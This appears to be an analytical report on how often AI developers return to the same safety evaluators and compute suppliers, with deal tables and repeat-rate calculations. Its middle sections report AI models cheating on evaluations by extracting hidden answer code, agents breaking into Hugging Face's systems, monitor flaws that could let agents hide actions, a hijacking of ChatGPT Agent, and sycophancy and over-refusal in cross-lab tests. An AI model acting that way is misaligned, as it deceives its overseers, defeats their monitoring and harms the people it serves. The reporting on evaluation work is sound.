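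OpenAI met the first of these needs within about two years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it listed METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the US and UK institutes as testers of o3, and said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The second took longer. Even for gpt-oss, OpenAI ran the fine-tuning itself and asked METR and others only to review its methods.

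The US and UK institutes first tested a model together in November 2024, when they examined Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published their results on OpenAI's o1 a month later. The National Security Agency and three other US agencies supplied experts to help the US institute with its tests. The institutes compared o1 with four earlier models, including both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST gives these results:

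| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

Apart from being somewhat better at cryptography, o1 performed about as well as the earlier models. But the version the institutes received often made errors when using software tools or formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from these errors, and said a better-optimised version might score higher on many tests.

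In July 2025 the US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began testing the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two vulnerabilities that it at first thought attackers could not use, then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and broke through OpenAI's protections about half the time. CAISI had tested OpenAI's systems before, but on a different subject, and early access helped it understand how the new product worked.

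### METR and Anthropic

Until 2025, METR's published work with Anthropic consisted of tests of Anthropic's models. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic shared both full and redacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version would leave out (METR, 2025). METR asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

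METR's access grew again the following spring. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR also examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

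On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks in its offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the models' design by default because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

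The six people on METR's embedded team cannot share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, so they may learn a great deal about Anthropic that METR cannot use in its next ordinary review. In the earlier example of Tarnside and Kestrow, by contrast, each deal that went well added to what the whole company knew about its partner.

METR's long record probably helped it get this access, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also publicly promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, when he called on the industry to slow down. The negotiations were difficult, and Reuters reported that Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

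Anthropic's three access tiers could give evaluators with a good record a formal way to gain more access. SecureBio published a pilot review of one risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the next. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, but Anthropic said it would consider giving the evaluator more access after this review.

NPR reported that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access, although Accenture had no published record of testing Anthropic's models. But by October, Anthropic described all its evaluator partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access.

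### OpenAI and its embedded evaluators

METR's long experience with OpenAI's models has made some of its tests easier. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain catastrophic risks. It therefore mainly had to check that the new model was an incremental improvement. However, a mistake in the first assessment would carry over into the second. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR says the GPT-5 assessment inspired it to extend this kind of work across the industry.

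METR still had trouble testing OpenAI's models despite its experience. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also warned that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring, and that outsiders could not check for this without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

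That summer OpenAI let METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each send one researcher to its offices to attack its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but were accompanied on site and used devices that never left the building. One flaw they found could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the system. Also that summer, METR staff and a Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

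On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access and length | Earlier engagements with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | 14 |
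| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | 13 |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, the tests and their results | None known |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, mainly to inform its own staff | None known |

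None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal staff messages on Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower.

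OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle to another test of the monitoring system but have not settled its scope, so it is not yet an engagement.

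### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it signed these agreements. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information and passing some of it to an outside AI safety organisation. The reports did not identify the information or the organisation.

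Korbak identified the organisation as METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

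OpenAI said its investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that firing the three researchers had anything to do with safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It also said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations.

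Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and neither side's public account includes the messages in question. Both accounts may be partly true, since a researcher who criticizes a company can also break its confidentiality rules, and the company can enforce those rules more strictly against critics than against others.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR within weeks, so the relationship did not depend entirely on him. This is some evidence that personal trust was not the main reason for the partnership. But OpenAI had publicly promised to admit evaluators, and dropping the best-known one right after the dismissals would have looked bad.

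OpenAI's November agreements with its evaluators came with detailed rules about which employees evaluators may talk to and how they may use what they hear. If trust between them had grown steadily, they should have needed fewer formal protections. OpenAI may have become more cautious after the alleged leak, or it may have wanted stricter rules because the evaluators would see more. Thezvi argues that the dismissals could also discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators, in which case METR and Apollo might learn less than their agreements allow.

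### Does a longer relationship bring deeper access?

Nine of the 15 evaluator-developer pairs in the record have worked together more than once. Access clearly deepened in the three pairs with the most engagements: METR with Anthropic, METR with OpenAI, and Apollo with OpenAI. The US institute's early access to ChatGPT Agent may be a fourth case. SecureBio and the UK institute have published too little about their access to show a trend. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its list includes three later OpenAI models but no later Anthropic ones.

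However, newcomers also gained deeper access. Transluce and Goodfire became embedded evaluators in what seem to be their first engagements with OpenAI. Google and Meta let METR read their internal models' raw reasoning in the first exercise with a published date. Perhaps developers gave all evaluators more access in 2026, as their models grew more capable and public concern increased. Any evaluator that had worked with them for years would then have gained deeper access, even if its record made no difference.

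One way to avoid this problem is to compare evaluators that worked with the same developer at the same time. At Anthropic in October 2026, METR had about ten earlier engagements and the highest tier of access, while SecureBio had one earlier engagement and the lowest tier. At OpenAI in November, Apollo had 14 earlier engagements and a four-month assignment, while Transluce had no earlier engagements and a six-week assignment. Both comparisons fit the idea that developers give more access to more experienced evaluators.

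But these are only two comparisons, and the evaluators do different work. Someone who reviews a chapter on biological weapons needs to see less of a company's internal systems than someone who checks how its agents behave. METR's work with OpenAI is also evidence against the pattern, since after 13 engagements METR still got a narrower assignment than it had asked for.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

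The table excludes the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in summer 2025, because each company was both developer and evaluator. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. A version of Claude did most of the testing as an automated auditor, inventing situations and holding long conversations with each model. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually with no indication of which model had produced them. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

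Bowman and colleagues found that when GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, the help was usually detailed and a simple direct request was often enough to get it. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In some conversations, models came to encourage a simulated user's apparent delusions. The o3 model wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

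Anthropic had less access to OpenAI's models than to its own. It could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and its tools did not work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. Bowman and colleagues therefore warned against precise numerical comparisons between the two companies' models.

OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to see whether they followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), made up facts or schemed. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in the test for made-up facts, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful.

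Relations between Anthropic and OpenAI worsened before they published their findings. On 1 August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through its API, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and for benchmarking, the comparison of models on standard tests. The two companies published together on 27 August, as planned. The tests were complete by then, so the joint publication is weak evidence about whether the companies would have agreed to start new ones.

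The public record shows no second exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies called the first one a pilot, but OpenAI did not mention it three months later when it described its work with outside testers. Anthropic said the exercise had revealed limitations in its own models and improved its tests, so it had something to gain from another.

### Tests that leave no record

The published record omits some partnerships. METR names Amazon as a past partner, but its list has no report on an Amazon model. METR also lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026, without naming the companies that took part. Published tests can be incomplete too, as when the UK institute did not release its biological findings on o1. The government institutes' work is especially easy to undercount because Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI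 and UK AISI* describes continuing tests rather than a series of separate ones.

Some developers publish nothing about outside tests. The system card for DeepSeek's v3.2 model mentioned no safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run tests and kept them private. DeepSeek could therefore have a long relationship with an evaluator or none at all.

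Name changes can also hide repeat partnerships. Anyone who treated ARC Evals and METR as different organisations would count METR's 2024 tests of GPT-4o as a new partnership. OpenAI named Pattern Labs as a tester of o3, and the same organisation later tested GPT-5 under its new name, Irregular.

Refusals are the most serious omission. Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 is known only because Apollo listed it. A developer that turns away an evaluator, or an evaluator that rejects a developer's terms, usually has no reason to announce it. The 75% figure is therefore not the chance that a developer will return to an evaluator. Calculating that would also require knowing each time the two could have worked together and did not.

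Release dates are a partial substitute. Apollo's list includes seven OpenAI releases from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. METR's list has reports on only three of them: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR may have been too busy to test the other four, OpenAI may not have asked, or METR may have tested them without publishing a report. These explanations would imply different things about the relationship, but METR's list doesn't show which is correct.

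## Which compute suppliers have AI developers gone back to?

Outsiders know more about compute deals than about safety tests, because investors want to see what a developer has promised to pay. Anthropic made its share prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The prospectus names Anthropic's main suppliers and gives the size and length of most of its large contracts. OpenAI has filed only a confidential prospectus, so most public information about its compute deals comes from announcements.

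Both companies have gone back to their earliest suppliers for far larger amounts than they first agreed. They have also taken on so many new suppliers that about half of the recorded deals are first deals with a supplier.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was a small research laboratory. Their agreement required OpenAI to run its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The two companies have since made at least six more agreements.

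| Date | What they agreed | Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion investment | Azure is OpenAI's only cloud |
| 2021 and 2023 | Two further investments, for a total of more than $13 billion | Unchanged |
| June 2024 | Azure's AI platform extends to Oracle's data centres, to give OpenAI more capacity | OpenAI still buys through Azure |
| January 2025 | A new Azure commitment of unpublished size | First refusal on new capacity |
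| October 2025 | A further $250 billion of Azure services | First refusal ends |
| April 2026 | Amended terms, with no announced purchase | "Primary cloud partner" |

In the January 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the work before going to another supplier (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others.

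In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal after nine months, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. They had been negotiating for almost a year, and Ámbito attributes the strain between them to OpenAI needing more computing power than Microsoft could provide.

In both 2025 agreements, OpenAI bought more from Microsoft and gained more freedom to buy elsewhere. The relationship therefore looks stronger if measured only by repeat deals, and weaker if measured only by exclusivity.

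Microsoft's separate exclusive right over where OpenAI sold its models lasted longer. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, though they still come to Azure first. OpenAI was already free to buy computing power elsewhere, so the end of exclusivity that Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) describes applies only to sales. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had deals with both Amazon's and Google's clouds by then.

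Microsoft has continued to earn more from OpenAI despite losing these rights. It received $24.1 billion from their commercial agreements in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the following three months, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). These totals do not show how much computing power OpenAI bought, because they include both payments for cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft has not said how much came from each.

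### Anthropic's oldest suppliers

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. In 2024 the two companies signed another financing agreement, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as its main training partner. Their third major agreement, on 20 April 2026, was much larger. Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS. According to the prospectus, the minimum is $110 billion over ten years.

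By October 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, Bloomberg reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

Anthropic has gone back to Google for compute at least twice. It announced in early 2023 that it would use Google's cloud, and Google made an early investment of $300 million in the company. In October 2025 Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. In April 2026 it signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic still called Amazon its most important cloud partner.

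Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus to $121.3 billion a week later. That commitment runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and averages about $16.6 billion a year, compared with $11 billion a year for Amazon. Anthropic also expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

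Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom come to $161.2 billion in rent, more than its minimum commitment to either Google or Amazon. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can borrow from Broadcom to help cover its lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that on 26 October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will spend $63 billion on Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic.

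Anthropic's partnership with Broadcom is the clearest case in AI of a new tie forming through a shared partner, Google. Anthropic was using Google's chips, called TPUs, before it dealt with Broadcom on this scale. Google did not have to recommend Broadcom, because Anthropic wanted more TPUs and Broadcom supplies them.

### Second deals within weeks or months

Some developers have signed again with a new supplier within months. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025. They added up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, for a maximum of about $22.4 billion. OpenAI also owned a stake in CoreWeave, worth about $350 million according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*.

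Anthropic and SpaceX expanded their deal even faster. On 6 May 2026 they announced that Anthropic would use more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand*, 2026). Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the expanded deal, worth nearly $45 billion over three years. Anthropic would pay a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came into service, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). So the companies agreed to the expansion before SpaceX could have delivered much of the capacity it had already promised.

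Anthropic and SpaceX had no known contract before May, but by October they had signed a series of deals worth up to $120.5 billion. Tom's Hardware puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers everything, which it expects to do in December 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon and Google, its oldest partners, average under $28 billion a year combined. Anthropic may well spend more than those minimums, though, and the SpaceX contracts are much easier to cancel.

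Microsoft's dealings with Anthropic have grown more gradually. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that Anthropic's prospectus gave a minimum commitment of $44.9 billion from November 2026 to May 2033, eleven months after its first commitment of $30 billion. The article puts the commitment at between $47.2 billion and $49.2 billion by 10 November. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* attributes the latest increase to a new $4.3 billion agreement. The earlier increase, of at least $14.9 billion, is harder to explain. The companies may have negotiated another, unannounced deal, or Anthropic may have used an option in the first one.

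### Why the totals cannot be compared

Journalists have published at least five totals for Anthropic's future spending on computing. They range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they measure different things.

| Total | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Spending that Anthropic expected, from a confidential draft of the prospectus | A decade |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute commitments, plus the later TPU capacity | Up to 20 years for some contracts |
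| $782–807 billion | Journalists' sum of the deals named in the October prospectus | 2026 to 2036 |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases on 2 November | To 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | The same total on 10 November | To 2045 |

The first figure in the table covers ten years of expected spending, while the last covers signed contracts that run for almost twenty, so the 74% difference between them doesn't show how much Anthropic's commitments grew in those six weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic expects to incur only $451.6 billion of the larger total before the end of 2030. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) also warns that a direct comparison would be imprecise. Only the last two figures in the table have the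 same basis, and they differ by 0.6%.

The figure of about $800 billion also combines different kinds of commitments. Tom's Hardware and MarketWatch each calculated a maximum of $807 billion from the October prospectus, in which Anthropic had left its own total blank. Both added contracts with a guaranteed minimum, such as Amazon's, to contracts with a maximum, such as SpaceX's, and to Anthropic's estimate for later TPU capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* therefore cautions against treating the result as the amount Anthropic is bound to pay. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases from the same document, or up to $750 billion with chip leases.

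Anthropic's own total, $895.4 billion, is the most complete, but Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions such as financing or regulatory approval, or falls under contracts that can be terminated. The total also leaves out the $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity that the sums of about $800 billion include.

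Removing that capacity from Tom's Hardware's sum leaves $657 billion for the named deals. Adding Google's $6.8 billion increase brings this to about $664 billion, roughly $230 billion less than Anthropic's own total. Much of what Anthropic has promised to pay must therefore be in contracts that the October prospectus did not describe individually. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors found some smaller contracts in other companies' publications, including a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf and a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion.

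Most of the growth in Anthropic's compute commitments must have come in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026. The largest agreements with Amazon and SpaceX also date from 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is therefore misleading when it dates the signing of $417 billion of compute deals to 31 December 2025.

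### Repeats and first deals

The next table counts deals under the strict rule, which requires a new decision by both sides. It includes agreements that supplied computing power or changed the terms for it, but not deals that were only share purchases. A deal among three companies counts once for each supplier. A case is unclear if the second agreement may have been part of the first, or if the developer may have used an existing option.

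| Developer | Supplier | First deal | Clear repeats | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 2019 | 6 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | June 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | March 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | AMD | October 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | January 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Amazon and Google | By April 2026 | None counted | 0 |
| Anthropic | Google | 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 2023 | 2 | 0 |
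| Anthropic | Microsoft | November 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | November 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | By March 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | May 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Lambda | By August 2026 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | AMD, Akamai, CoreWeave, Nscale and TeraWulf | By November 2026 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI has seven first deals and nine or ten repeats, so 56% to 59% of its deals were with a supplier it had already used. Anthropic has 12 first deals and eight to 12 repeats, so 40% to 50% of its deals were repeats. These are minimum counts, because companies do not announce every contract.

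It is unclear whether OpenAI's 2025 agreements with Oracle count as one deal or two. The companies signed for up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in July, and two months later Oracle agreed to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over five years. Global Finance describes these as separate deals but gives both the same value, so they may be one contract that the companies announced in stages.

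Microsoft accounts for six of OpenAI's nine clear repeats. OpenAI's deals with other suppliers include six first deals and only three clear repeats. Anthropic's repeats are spread more evenly, over five suppliers. Its newer suppliers have had only a few months to win a second contract, so their low number of repeats does not mean Anthropic was unhappy with them.

Anthropic seems to return to its oldest suppliers less when its deals are measured by dollar value instead of number. In the October prospectus, Google and Amazon account for $224.5 billion of the $657 billion in named deals, or 34%. The share rises to 59% if Broadcom's leases, which are for Google's type of chip, count as a continuation of the relationship with Google. A developer can thus sign with a new company and keep using the same technology, or go back to an earlier supplier for something different.

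The repeat rate for compute is lower than the 75% rate for safety tests, but the two are not directly comparable because one agreement can cover several tests. Under the strict rule, 23% to 74% of testing engagements were repeats, and both developers' compute rates fall within that range.

#### The new suppliers

OpenAI's new suppliers include several chip-makers. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advises OpenAI, lists a partnership with AMD for six gigawatts of chips. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy its shares at a nominal price. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to take up to 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras in a deal reported at more than $10 billion.

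Anthropic signed its own first deal with AMD in 2026. It can buy up to two gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD can invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. The companies plan to have the first chips running in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic now also want more control over their data centres. OpenAI plans to lead the design and financing of a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia. Under Anthropic's programme, Anthropic Direct, partners secure the sites and power, and Anthropic leases the equipment.

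Anthropic needed new suppliers partly because it had misjudged demand. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, and that it plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. A company that plans this cautiously will usually be short of computing power. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company in 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts.

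Anthropic's existing suppliers may not have been willing or able to provide enough compute. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. Those three companies still signed some of Anthropic's largest contracts of the year. Anthropic seems to have wanted more compute from all its suppliers, so a deal with a new one did not usually mean an existing one had lost business.

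### Deals that stalled or lapsed

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and for OpenAI to install ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later Nvidia told its shareholders that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement, and Global Finance reports that the deal was still incomplete at the end of the year. The count excludes the letter because the deal was not final, just as Gulati and Gargiulo excluded alliances reported as probable.

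By mid-2026 OpenAI and Nvidia were reportedly discussing a different deal. OpenAI hoped to build a ten-gigawatt data centre in Ohio with up to $500 billion of debt, and Nvidia might guarantee as much as half of that debt if OpenAI bought its chips. OpenAI could rent Nvidia's chips from CoreWeave without either deal, so a stalled deal between a developer and a chip-maker may have little effect on which chips the developer uses.

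In August 2026 Lambda agreed to provide Anthropic with $34.9 billion of computing power, the larger part of commitments totalling $41.3 billion. Lambda then missed a deadline, which gave both companies the right to cancel. Eastmoney's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026) reports that Lambda failed to finish a data centre on time. TNOnline and ServerNews report that Lambda had not secured the lease on the building, which is an earlier step. Their version matches the condition in the October prospectus, so Lambda may have been much further from delivering than Eastmoney's account suggests.

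Neither company had given notice to cancel by 10 November, and Anthropic said it did not currently intend to. This is not a repeated deal, but Anthropic was free to leave a supplier that had failed at the first step and chose to wait. Anthropic was also short of computing power, and finding a replacement might have taken longer than Lambda needed to solve its problem.

Microsoft, which rents AI capacity from other companies as well as supplying it, has been less willing to stay with a supplier. In 2026 it began to wind down one such rental agreement with Oracle. Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the agreement relied on older Nvidia chips that no longer met Microsoft's needs. Because chips age quickly, a supplier can lose the next contract even if it delivered everything it promised.

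Oracle replied that demand for its older chips was strong. It said that customers renewed or took over the capacity that came up for renewal in one recent quarter at prices 20% higher than before, although most of the chips were at least four years old. Oracle did not report the customers who stayed separately from those who replaced them. The higher price is evidence of a general shortage, but not of how many customers came back.

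### DeepSeek and Huawei

OpenAI and Anthropic can choose among at least a dozen suppliers between them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has far fewer because US export controls have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the model's technical report. The US government stopped H800 sales to China in 2023. It restricted Nvidia's next substitute, the H20, in April 2025 but relented that summer. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

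The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training run failed. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model. DeepSeek kept working with Huawei, and an experimental model it released in September worked on Ascend chips from the day it came out.

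In the learning example with Tarnside and Kestrow, a supplier that fails its first job drops from 0.5 to 0.33. A customer with a dozen other suppliers would probably try another one next. But DeepSeek had a strong reason to keep working with Huawei after the failure, because it could not count on being able to buy Nvidia's chips in future.

The count excludes DeepSeek's relationships with Nvidia and Huawei because DeepSeek has published no contract with either company. DeepSeek may have returned to Nvidia's chips without a deal with Nvidia, since it could train on chips it already owned. It could also get Huawei's chips without dealing with Huawei, by buying them through a reseller or renting them from a Chinese cloud company. The reported visit by Huawei engineers is better evidence of a tie, since both companies would have had to agree to it.

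## Do repeated compute deals show trust, calculation or dependence?

About half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's known compute deals were with suppliers they had already used. This is weak evidence of a preference, because a developer choosing suppliers at random would also return to some of them. The contracts are more useful because they set out what each side has promised and what it would cost to leave.

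### How many repeats would chance produce?

Suppose a developer signs ten deals and picks the supplier for each at random from the same five companies. The chance that it never picks a particular supplier is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. On average it therefore uses 5 × (1 − 0.107), or about 4.5, of the five. Those account for 4.5 first deals, and the other 5.5 are repeats. For *n* deals and *k* suppliers, the average number of repeats is

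*n* − *k*(1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ)

OpenAI made 16 clearly separate deals with seven suppliers. Nine were repeats, while chance would give 9.6. Anthropic made 20 deals with 12 suppliers. Eight were repeats, while chance would give 10.1. By this measure, neither company favours its old suppliers.

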